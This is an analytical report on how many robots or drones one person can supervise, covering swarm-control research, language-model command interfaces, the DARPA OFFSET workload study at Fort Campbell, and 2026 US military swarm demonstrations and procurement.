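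These rules can produce a flock, in which all the robots travel the same way, or a torus, in which they circle a common centre. The rules don't specify either shape. Both are stable, so the group tends to return to its pattern after a small disturbance. An operator can guide the group with a small push or switch it from circling to travelling with a larger one.

Brown and colleagues argue that an operator who can influence every robot in a group at once can change the group's behavior quickly. An operator who controls only one robot may need a long time to do so, or may never succeed. But broadcasting to every robot makes the operator a central controller, and much of the appeal of a flock is that it doesn't depend on one.

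### Why it can help to wait

Neglect makes an independent robot perform worse, but a flock may need time to settle after a command. If the operator gives another command too soon, the robots must agree on a direction all over again. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence" in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012).

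In one experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square to find coloured targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so operators needed to keep the group together. When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot misread it by a random amount. The robots then corrected the errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with their neighbours'. The operator could also turn on spacing rules, which pushed robots apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and pulled them together if they were more than 3 metres apart. Turning these rules on too early interfered with the averaging.

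Each person did the task under three conditions:

| Condition | Direction commands | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 10-second delay each way | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Same delay, with predicted positions on screen | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The swarm held together better in both conditions with a delay, apparently because people gave fewer commands and the robots had longer to settle. But with the delay alone, people found significantly fewer targets, probably because they were working with old information. When the delay came with a prediction of where the robots would be, people found nearly as many targets as without a delay, while giving about a third fewer direction commands. The experiment never varied waiting time by itself, so it doesn't show how long an operator should wait.

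Participants did well in two ways. Some let the robots agree on a direction before turning on the spacing rules, which made the group's direction more accurate. Others turned the rules on early and often, and covered more ground but steered less accurately.

Neglect benevolence probably matters less in a system like RISE, where each vehicle has its own destination and doesn't need to match its neighbours' direction. Even then, an operator who keeps replacing tactics will interrupt vehicles that have just reached their new positions.

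### Giving orders in ordinary language

Gestures and tactics require the operator to learn a system's vocabulary. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to let people use ordinary language instead. *SwarmChat* (2025) describes a chatbot for robot swarms that uses fixed rules to recognise what the user wants. These rules may work poorly with ambiguous requests. Many newer systems use a language model, but they differ in how much of the task they give it.

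Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, use a small language model to turn a spoken order into an action from a list of 13, a target such as "drone two" or "team red", any further details, and a confidence score. Other software then plans the flights. The researchers tested the system on synthetic speech in 11 accents, and deliberately left the target out of some commands and corrupted others. The better of two versions got both the action and the target right 70% of the time with clear audio and 63% with background noise. Speech recognition often turned "two" into "too" and "red" into "read", so the model had to work out what the speaker meant. No real operators took part. They might get better results, because some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand.

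The system also had trouble distinguishing "abort", which makes a drone return or land, from "suspend", which makes it hover. "Stop what you are doing" could mean either. Under the researchers' rules, the operator must confirm critical commands such as "abort" even when the software's confidence is high. This prevents some accidental aborts but delays intended ones, which is a problem if the operator needs to stop a swarm quickly.

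*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose where drones should look. The operator might write that one of the houses could be on fire, and the model marks places to inspect on an aerial map. Fixed software then divides these places among up to five drones. In an early version, the model also wrote the code for this step, and one model changed the scale of the coordinates without any warning, which shifted every route.

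In 255 simulated missions, the drones found the incident 244 times. In five of the 11 failures, the model hadn't placed a waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over it but the recognition software didn't report it. A typical mission returned 37 pictures for the operator to check, and many were false alarms. In a typical wildfire mission, only 57% of the pictures showed the fire. An operator can write a one-sentence command for five drones as quickly as for one, but checking the results can still take a while.

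Using more drones didn't save much time either, because every drone still had to fly out to the area and back. Five drones completed the flight in 363 seconds on average, compared with 505 for one. Sending extra drones can therefore waste aircraft even when the command takes the operator no extra effort.

In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the swarm's controls before the mission. The user demonstrates a hand gesture and describes how the robots should respond, and the model writes the code. In 270 tests, the robots' behaviour matched the intended behaviour 91% of the time. This fell to 69% for requests that asked for a new shape and gave no more than moderate detail. Users can try the controls in a simulator first, and the model is not involved while they steer the robots.

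Three people used their own gestures to steer 50 simulated robots and completed every task. One task was to split the swarm and push two balls into two goals. One person did this with 26 gestures when the robots moved accurately, but needed 205 when the researchers added random errors to the robots' wheel speeds. The number of robots was the same, but the operator had to correct the group constantly because it no longer moved as expected.

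A language model can also produce a wrong plan that passes the software's checks. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system with 20 simulated robots. When an operator asked for a column, the model once planned a side-by-side line. The plan passed the checks because its format was correct, and the robots formed the wrong shape. Three other plans sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling.

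Tuzov and colleagues also tested several language models on 44 types of command. Five models running locally passed between 70% and 87% of the checks when the researchers did not enforce an output format, and the best result from a larger hosted model was 95%. Some checks were loose. One counted the destinations the model gave and confirmed that they were distinct, but did not test whether they were the ones requested. The researchers report 18 simulated missions in which the robots completed every task, but two of these replaced runs that had failed before a software change, so the perfect score is weak evidence of reliability.

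*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, describes a system that uses a language model only to translate what the operator wants and to help people review evidence. Separate rules can then block any action that would break a hard limit. The paper reports simulations in which the system coordinated teams of 200 aircraft. Rules like these could keep a drone out of forbidden airspace, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the drones from forming a line abreast when the operator wanted a column, because both formations may be safe. Showing the operator the plan before the vehicles move could catch that mistake, but it would use up some of the time the single command saved.

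Most of these results come from simulations, though Nazzari and colleagues also demonstrated their system with four and six small robots. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) describes the same limitation in research on spoken drone control, and adds that current systems rely heavily on cloud computing. Ameri and colleagues avoid that by running their model locally, as an army that expects jamming would probably have to do.

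### What a summary leaves out

Nobody can watch a hundred camera feeds, so a swarm's display has to summarise them. Brown and colleagues argue that people should perceive and manage the state of the whole group, such as a flock heading north, instead of the movements of each robot. RISE colours each tactic black while it is waiting, blue while it is running, green if it has succeeded and red if it has failed. Its map can tint unseen areas dark and gradually turn seen areas magenta over 20 minutes as the information ages. An operator who wants to know whether a vehicle has checked the east side recently can probably find out faster from this map than from a hundred videos.

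According to Taranta and colleagues, the same display uses orange both for vehicles that are out of action and for vehicles that have not reported for seven seconds. A vehicle that has stopped reporting may be working normally behind a building, so an operator deciding whether to send a replacement needs to know which of the two orange means.

A summary can also be accurate but cover the wrong group of robots. In one simulation by Tuzov and colleagues, the software reported "All agents arrived" while a robot the operator had requested was still at its starting point. The software had made a new plan without that robot, then checked only whether the others had arrived. Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing separately which robots the operator requested, which the software included in its plan, which it skipped, and which arrived.

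Good performance can make such errors harder to spot. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, cite evidence that people are less likely to notice a failure when automation has been consistently reliable, and they expect the same with a swarm that works well at first. A more detailed display may not solve this. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) notes that an operator's attention can be diverted or fixed too narrowly on one thing.

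Diagnosing a faulty vehicle requires details that a summary leaves out. If a drone stops halfway through a search, the cause could be its battery, a sensor, the radio or a mistake in its instructions. RISE lets people open a vehicle's camera feed, logs and component readings, but Northrop Grumman gave most of the diagnostic work to a separate "swarm health engineer". The operator runs the tactics and can ask the engineer to investigate a fault or command an individual vehicle.

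The work of diagnosing faults still grows with the number of vehicles. If each drone in a group of a hundred developed a fault once every two hours on average, a new fault would appear about every 72 seconds. If each fault took three minutes to diagnose, the swarm would need three engineers to keep up, even though one person could send it off with a single 20-second command.

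## Did one person really supervise a hundred robots?

The most detailed test of one person running a swarm of about a hundred vehicles took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an American army base. It was the final exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA program on how small infantry units might use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. DARPA paid two teams to build complete systems. Northrop Grumman built RISE, with its drawn tactics. The defence company Raytheon BBN led the team that built CCAST, which also included Oregon State University and a company called SIFT. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) monitored the people who commanded the CCAST swarm. They answer the title's question "Yes!", though all three work for organisations that helped build the system.

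### The mission

The robots searched a mock town about 300 metres across, with roughly 45 buildings. In the scenario Taranta and colleagues describe, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion there, and the swarm had to find and secure high-value targets. The organisers had put up 1,901 AprilTags, printed square patterns that a cheap camera can read like a barcode. The tags stood for things such as hostile fighters, civilians, bombs, medics and clues. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter, so that a "bomb" could disable any robot that came too close. Disabled drones flew back to the launch area, and disabled ground robots drove to a medic if the swarm had found one.

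A mission usually began with a survey of the buildings. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that each building took five drones, four for the sides and one for the roof. A hundred drones surveying buildings are therefore doing 20 jobs. Later phases used the drones' findings to locate the target and then secure it.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, which they could turn, enlarge or move through. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment and current task. There was no live video, which the team had tried in earlier exercises and found to be poor in quality and to use too much bandwidth. The commander worked inside a building and could hear drones taking off but not see them.

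Before each shift, the team wrote a mission plan and could test it in simulation. The plan grouped tactics behind virtual buttons, and one press could send dozens of vehicles to one side of the town. The commander could also order new tactics during the mission and usually let the software choose the vehicles. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that launching a plan hardly changed the commander's workload because it took only the press of a button. But one commander complained that the interface offered no real way to change the plan once the mission had started. The workload figures also leave out the effort of writing the plan. One person could command so many vehicles partly because people had made some of the decisions earlier, when they had more time.

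### How many robots were there?

Published totals vary. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions up to 250 vehicles at once. Adams and colleagues write that the swarms at Fort Campbell had up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, which received commands in the same way as the real ones.

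Those maximums do not describe a single deployment. Brown and Adams give 139 drones and 44 ground robots as the team's entire fleet. The workload study's appendix lists the vehicles planned for each shift, and no shift matches the 130 and 30 reported in the press or reaches 250. The table shows those planned counts alongside the share of workload estimates that the researchers classified as overload.

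| Shift | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0% |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | 93, then 0 | 118, then 80 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 91 | 30 (added later) | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 118 planned, 81 later | up to 125 | 6.1% |
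| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Even the appendix has errors. It gives 93 real vehicles for 14 November, but the separate counts of drones and ground robots add up to 86.

No commander working alone had a hundred real vehicles in action on any of these shifts. The closest to a full launch was on 16 November, when the team set out 91 and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 later in the shift, after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. On 17 November, most of the 118 planned vehicles stayed on the ground because the radio network failed. On the last day the team set out 140 real vehicles, but two commanders divided the town between them. An earlier exercise may have come closer, with up to 50 drones and 60 ground robots under one commander,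 though those two maximums may come from different shifts.

Simulated vehicles take up some of a commander's attention, since somebody still has to give them orders and follow their progress. But they are easier to manage than real ones because they never block one another's path and always carry out their orders, whereas real vehicles sometimes failed to launch.

### How the researchers estimated workload

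Adams and colleagues treated workload as the sum of five kinds of demand: thinking, speaking, listening, seeing and moving. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table recorded noise. Software took 30 seconds of each signal at a time and calculated its average, how much it varied and whether it was rising or falling. Neural networks converted these figures into a score for each kind of demand, and every five seconds the software combined the scores:

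workload = 100 × (measured demands + assumed values for missing ones) ÷ 70.4

The score of 70.4 is the highest total in the computer model that supplied the assumed values. A result of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. The researchers took these thresholds from earlier work and the neural networks from an experiment in which each person supervised a single simulated aircraft. So the threshold of 60 was not based on observations of when swarm commanders start to make mistakes.

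Several of the measurements were missing. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average from the model for visual demand on every shift. That average could not show when a commander suddenly had too much to look at, even though the researchers expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job and one commander ranked it first. The noise meter worked on only five shifts, and even then it gave good readings only about 22% of the time. The researchers replaced the rest with random values close to the average. Speech data were also missing from several shifts.

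Missing visual peaks would make the overload figure too low, but stress probably raised it. A nervous person's heart beats faster, and the software sometimes scored a commander who was barely moving as physically overloaded. Scores averaged about 47, with a standard deviation of about 6, so an error of a few points could change the overload figure considerably.

The workload estimates did follow events, rising while a commander prepared orders and generally falling afterwards. But one result is hard to explain. The highest share of overload came on a rainy afternoon when a commander supervised 26 simulated vehicles from a hotel conference room. That shift also had the highest average workload estimate, but the commander's own workload ratings were the lowest of any shift. Either the commander didn't notice the strain, or the software was measuring something other than workload.

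### How overload could be both frequent and rare

The researchers classified 377 of their 12,181 usable estimates as overload. They report this as 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. The correct share is 3.1%. With one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours.

The study's abstract nevertheless says that workload crossed the threshold "frequently". Both statements are accurate because the crossings were common but short. Eight of the 12 shifts included at least one. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and Adams stressed in her interview that overload was never sustained.

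For a military commander, the timing of those minutes matters more than their share of the day. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when the swarm was busiest, 16% of the estimates fell in the overload range. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about two and a half kilometres in four minutes and 15 seconds, which is eight times the width of the mock town.

### What overloaded the commanders

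Visitors came to watch on 16 November, and the team wanted every working vehicle moving from the start. So many launched together from a small area that they blocked one another. A commander would normally give the vehicles time to find their own way out, just as an operator can help a flock by leaving it alone. With visitors watching, this commander stepped in early and ordered individual vehicles to move, and the workload estimate rose.

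The estimate peaked at 70, seven minutes into the shift. By then the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck, and whether the ones flying home had finished their tasks or been disabled by the "enemy". The longest overload of that day, three and a half minutes, came while the commander was trying to count the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries, the kind of information a swarm's display is supposed to show at a glance.

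The next day, the wind gusted at 28 miles per hour and the radio network failed repeatedly. The longest overload of the exercise happened while the commander tried to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through software that kept failing. When the team finally launched real drones, drones of one model began falling out of the sky. Teammates asked the commander to bring the rest back, but the interface was not receiving the drones' positions, and the commander couldn't send the order for several minutes.

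Choosing vehicles by hand was also a strain. One commander reported that on some shifts the software assigned tasks to both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones one at a time. A mistake could have launched a real drone next to a member of the safety crew. The commander felt "red lined" whenever they could not trust the automatic choice.

The operator could easily send out a group but had trouble finding out what had gone wrong with part of it. Some of the overload was avoidable. Every CCAST vehicle needed a clear line to one base station, and restarting that network meant restarting every vehicle. Taranta and colleagues had similar trouble with fixed access points in early exercises and switched to a network in which the robots relay one another's messages.

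A low workload score does not show that the commander was in control. On the final afternoon, the two commanders lost contact with all their vehicles at about 14:35. Five minutes later, with nothing to do, the commander whom the researchers were monitoring scored 34, the lowest of the ten readings they list for that shift. One commander said "we were flying blind" of another occasion, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old and the commanders kept sending out vehicles anyway.

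### The people around the commander

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but many other people kept it running. Safety spotters stood around the town. A team member set up the software that passed orders to the vehicles. Others changed batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If a hundred drones flew continuously on 20-minute batteries, the crew would have to change five batteries a minute. Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled drones, after waiting for enough of them to land.

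Some of these people also shared the mental work. Adams and colleagues mention a team member who chose which plans and tactics the commander should issue, including which building to survey. The experimenter passed on radio messages, so the commander didn't have to follow the whole conversation. But both commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload. One disliked being asked for information and given new tasks in quick succession.

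Adding a second commander had mixed effects too. On the last afternoon, one commander felt that sharing the town reduced the workload. The other felt that it added work, because they had to warn each other about possible conflicts and determine whose orders had caused what they saw near the boundary.

### Two insiders and a town full of barcodes

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since it began in 2017. They used the interface for three to eight hours in a normal week. Their results can show that the job is possible, but they provide little evidence of how many soldiers could learn it or how long training would take. Developers also know the software's faults. On 17 November the commander repaired a display problem mid-shift, which an ordinary operator could hardly have done.

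The barcodes also made identification easier. When a camera read a tag, the software looked up what it stood for and the interface showed the right symbol. No one had to decide from a blurred image whether a person was a fighter or a resident, so the exercise did not test engagement decisions.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say a team member had to command because of the cost, the risk and the unfinished state of the technology. DARPA used tags so that the teams could concentrate on building larger swarms, and the researchers accept that less reliable recognition might raise the commander's workload. Even a few live video feeds would probably raise it too. In her interview, Adams called the study a first step towards collecting more data.

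Their main defence is that a laboratory cannot reproduce the conditions at the site. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day there, seven days a week, and worked from an unheated tent. The commander's room was often colder than the air outside, and the commanders kept the hand controllers inside their clothes so that they would work. Drones crashed, networks failed and the organisers changed the mission from one shift to the next. This is a good argument against the many swarm studies that use only simulated robots. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the tags, because software can look up what a barcode means just as easily in cold weather.

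### One operator, 174 vehicles

Northrop Grumman's team claimed an even larger number. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator, using a laptop and a mouse, controlled 84 real drones and 90 real ground robots at the same time. In one example, the operator sent out every available vehicle using nine tactics and 14 marks on the map.

That operator had a narrower job than a CCAST commander. A separate swarm commander made the plan and decided what to do next, and the health engineer dealt with faults. A field operations officer and eight or nine support staff looked after the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues say they divided the roles so that no one would be overloaded. There were 58 vehicles per person counting only the commander, the operator and the engineer, and about 14 counting everyone. The lower figure is a poor measure of control because it includes people who changed batteries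 and did not direct drones, but an army that wants to save personnel would still have to pay all of them.

DARPA had expected some division of labour. Timothy Chung, the program manager, wanted "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander", as Steinquest (2021) reported in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) mentions combined operations with more than 300 vehicles. On the largest joint shift, the two teams together set out 321 real vehicles, but two CCAST commanders ran one half of the town and Northrop Grumman's team ran the other.

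Taranta and colleagues did not measure the operator's workload, but they give some evidence of the swarm's performance. In one run, 100 vehicles found about 600 tags in roughly the first 20 minutes. The swarm mostly did reconnaissance, because the ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings. When hardware failed or the automation fell short, the operator could not create new work for the group, and vehicles sat idle. The researchers expect better hardware and new tactics to fix this, and they say a proper user study should follow.

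### What the exercise proves about span of control

The CCAST results show that a highly trained insider, working from a prepared plan with a support crew, could send out 74 real vehicles within 35 minutes and redirect them for the rest of a two-hour shift. Overload occurred but passed within minutes. The total exceeds a hundred if simulated vehicles are included. Northrop Grumman's figure of 174 real vehicles supports the idea that one person can give orders to a very large group, provided other people plan the mission and handle the faults. Both results are well above the four or five vehicles that many operators could manage one by one, so this part of the "yes" is credible.

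Span of control, however, depends on an acceptable standard of performance, and neither team set one. Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but don't report what share of the tags the swarm found, how many orders went wrong, or how long the commanders took to notice problems. They also didn't repeat one mission with 20, 50 and 100 vehicles while keeping everything else the same. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the commanders were near a limit, or whether 50 robots would have done the job just as well.

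The exercise also had no enemy who fought back intelligently. The simulated bombs and fighters disabled many robots, but the radio failures were accidents, and the team could stop and restart everything. Under deliberate jamming, a commander might have to decide what to do without knowing where the vehicles were or whether they had received the last order.

### Has anyone repeated it with outsiders?

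DARPA planned to try the swarm with a different operator in early 2022 at the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment, a trial of new equipment at Fort Benning. Scott Ponsor, a DARPA contractor, told Steinquest that a trained soldier would command the swarm instead of an engineer and then assess the technology. Army Recognition's *Raytheon Intelligence Space demonstrates drone swarm control solution in DARPA field exercise* says that DARPA had contracted the CCAST team to take part. The trial ended in March 2022, according to *AEWE 2022 hones Army modernization advances at Soldier and small unit level* (Thompson, 2022). There appear to be no published results for a soldier commanding the OFFSET swarm there.

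Newer demonstrations have involved armed forces directly. In January 2025 Sweden's defence minister announced a Saab system that lets one soldier control up to 100 small drones, Jennings reported in *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*. The Swedish forces later demonstrated it at a northern exercise, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Arctic Strike 25 dronarsvarmar och nordisk interoperabilitet*. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which soldiers worked with scientists and engineers on uncrewed systems and shared data between countries. Neither effort seems to have produced public measurements of an operator's workload or mistakes. Five years after Fort Campbell, the best public data on the workload of commanding a real swarm of this size still come from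 two of the people who built the swarm used there.

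## What have American programs shown, and what are they building?

The vehicles in the largest American swarm demonstrations carried no live weapons. The armed American swarm with the clearest published count in 2026 had four drones. OFFSET at Fort Campbell used many vehicles but only simulated attacks. The table covers five other demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Vehicles | People giving orders | Set beforehand | Left to the vehicles | Weapons |
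|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 aircraft | One | Group behaviours | Following a leader | None |
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 micro-drones | Unclear | Tasks and a box of airspace | Paths and formation | None |
| CODE, 2019 | 6 real aircraft, up to 14 simulated | A small mission team | Goals and limits | Sharing out tasks, changing routes | Simulated |
| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | 4 drones | One | Targets, according to the contractor | Details of the attack | Armed drones, mock tanks |
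| Shield AI in Oklahoma, 2026 | Two types, number unclear | Unclear | A general plan | Routes and who attacks what | Strike drones, live fire unclear |

### Fifty aircraft, then a hundred

In August 2015 a team from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once with one operator. Timothy Chung, who later managed OFFSET, led the team. The aircraft flew in two groups of 25, and those in each group followed a leader, so the operator had two groups to direct instead of 50 aircraft. The flight was mainly a test of whether so many aircraft could launch, communicate and stay apart. They did not have to search for anything or deal with an enemy.

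Perdix doubled the number a year later, in October 2016, when three Navy fighter jets released 103 of these drones over China Lake, California. Each weighed 290 grams and could fly for about 20 minutes. The drones had no leader. They shared information, closed up when one dropped out, and could work out together whether they had finished a task. In formation flight, that last ability only tells the group when to move on, but in an attack it could mean leaving software to decide whether a target is destroyed or needs another strike, which is much more serious. Public accounts don't make clear how many people directed the drones.

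Two older Navy projects, SWARM and LOCUST, were more modest than their names suggest. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), SWARM used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and LOCUST relied on choreography.

DARPA's CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) used far fewer aircraft but gave them a harder task. DARPA wanted one person to supervise six or more aircraft in places where an enemy jams radio and satellite navigation. In a 2019 test in Arizona, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. When the testers cut communications and GPS, the aircraft continued the mission, dividing up tasks and reacting to new threats under goals that people had set earlier. CODE is better evidence than Perdix of what a wartime swarm would have to do, but the commander cannot change what the aircraft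 do while the link is down.

### One operator, three mock tanks

On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon ran the first experiment of Swarm Forge, a project for testing ways to fight with AI, at Camp Blanding in Florida. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that one operator commanded three types of armed first-person-view drones, which struck their targets at almost the same time. The official called it the first "kinetic" (armed) drone swarm on American soil.

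Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The Pentagon's video shows one lead drone and three expendable attackers hitting three mock tanks within seconds. Its narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026).

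Both could be true. The operator may have marked three tanks on a screen, after which the leader found the same tanks with its own camera and passed on their positions. In that case a person made three engagement decisions. If the leader picked out the tanks by itself, the person may have made only one decision, to attack whatever it found. A viewer couldn't tell from a 90-second video which happened. Even if the operator chose every target, choosing three is easy, and the experiment can't show whether one person could choose thirty with the same care.

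In its next request for Swarm Forge, the Pentagon asked companies for drones with automatic target recognition (software that classifies what a camera sees) and for "dynamic operator control" of that software (DefenseScoop, 2026). It also asked for "in-field learning" that could adjust confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission.

Changing a confidence threshold can matter more than any single order because it affects every drone in the group. Suppose the software scores each object from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles a tank, and the swarm treats anything above 90 as a tank. Lowering the threshold to 70 would catch more tanks under camouflage nets, but the swarm would probably also mistake more tractors for tanks. The request's wording could describe either an operator changing the threshold or software changing it after learning from the mission. DefenseScoop notes that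 the request did not explicitly address how Swarm Forge would work out the military's doctrine for using such swarms.

### What companies tested in 2026

Shield AI, an American defence company, makes an autopilot called Hivemind that can run on different makers' aircraft. In Oklahoma it flew a mixed group of drones: Shield AI's own V-BAT, which takes off vertically and can circle for hours, and fast Hornet strike drones from the European company Destinus. The best available description is third-hand, in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on other news reports. The V-BAT relayed radio signals between the ground station and the Hornets. The team loaded a general plan before take-off, and in flight Hivemind recalculated routes and reassigned targets between drones without human help.

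The test described in that article doesn't support its headline, which says the operator is no longer needed. The V-BAT was there partly to pass updated missions and coordinates to the Hornets when jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground, which would be pointless if people had nothing further to tell them. Reassigning targets can also mean two different things. If a person has approved five targets and a drone fails, giving its target to another drone doesn't change what gets attacked. Adding a sixth target would be a new engagement decision. The article mentions only reassignment.

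*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November Hivemind flew larger drones, uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants as partners for its fighters, in a "multi-ship" formation. The jets practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see. The same month, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany with coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles, according to *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026).

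Lockheed Martin describes a defensive system in which a truck launches self-organising drones against incoming drones. It says one operator managed the swarm while the system kept the operator's workload "to a minimum". The company also reports a "terminal-guidance lock", meaning a drone had fixed on its target for the final approach. It says this established the ability to intercept, which is a weaker claim than saying the drones shot anything down.

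No publicly reported American test in 2026 appears to have put a hundred or more real vehicles under one operator, though classified tests may have. On the public evidence, progress since Fort Campbell has been in arming drones, mixing different makes and coping with jamming, but not in the number of vehicles each person controls.

### A $100 million contest

The Pentagon's main public effort to increase the number of vehicles one person can direct is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to the Replicator purchasing drive. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of different vehicles.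 The announcement doesn't specify how many vehicles one person must be able to direct.

DIU gave companies 12 days to apply. The contest then runs in "sprints", and a company that fails one cannot enter the next. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* reports five phases, the first with software only and later ones with real vehicles. Later stages call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". "Launch to termination" has no public definition. It may simply mean running vehicles from take-off to the end of the mission, but an attack drone's mission usually ends with a strike.

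The plan is for five phases in six months, or about five weeks each. This schedule is a good way to weed out software that doesn't work, but it leaves little time to measure how a range of ordinary soldiers perform with 20, 50 and 100 vehicles, a comparison that wasn't made at Fort Campbell.

The Pentagon had chosen contestants by mid-February, so six months would have ended around August. On 19 November it announced that the program had advanced, but gave no results and said it would publish them when the challenge was complete. In the statement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon says the program is building software that reduces operators' workload. Without results, readers cannot check how much the software reduces workload, or with how many vehicles.

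### From a sentence to an order

DIU wants the software to carry out commands such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", one of two quoted by Breaking Defense. In that formation, each vehicle sits behind and to the left of the one in front. The order names the vehicles and the shape, so the software only has to work out spacing and routes. The operator can check these on the map and would easily spot a wrong shape.

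The other order is to hold position, save batteries and wait, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It is about as quick to say but leaves far more undecided. Somebody has to define a threat. A warship might count and a fishing boat might not, but a fishing boat speeding straight towards the harbour is harder to classify. The software also has to determine when something has crossed the line, perhaps from a poor radar reading. And the order doesn't specify whether the vehicles should then report the threat, follow it, block its path or attack it.

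A human crew would fill these gaps from training, earlier briefings and the mission's rules. The software could use settings that people entered beforehand, or it could ask. But asking each time would bring back the workload the Pentagon wants to remove, and Breaking Defense describes part of the technical challenge as making software that adapts its plan without stopping for new instructions. How much a person decides therefore depends less on the spoken order than on how its terms are defined in the software and whether the operator knows those definitions.

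Spoken commands introduce further errors, especially with background noise. The contestants can use much larger models than the small one Ameri and colleagues tested, at least where they have a connection. DIU warns in its guidance that the software may eventually have to run without the cloud, which would limit it to models that fit on a computer in the field.

### Which AI companies took part

Most public information about the contestants comes from Bloomberg's reporters, who relied largely on unnamed sources and on documents they had seen. The companies appear to have accepted quite different roles.

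OpenAI joined through two defence companies whose bids the Pentagon selected. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI planned to work on the entire project, according to Manson. Palantir, a data-software company, also competed.

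Anthropic proposed using its model Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drone fleet, but not to make targeting or weapons decisions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The company opposes fully autonomous weapons but did not think the work crossed that line, because a human could still watch the system and stop it. This argument for a human on the loop depends on that person having enough time to intervene and a working radio link. The Pentagon did not select the bid, for reasons Bloomberg could not establish.

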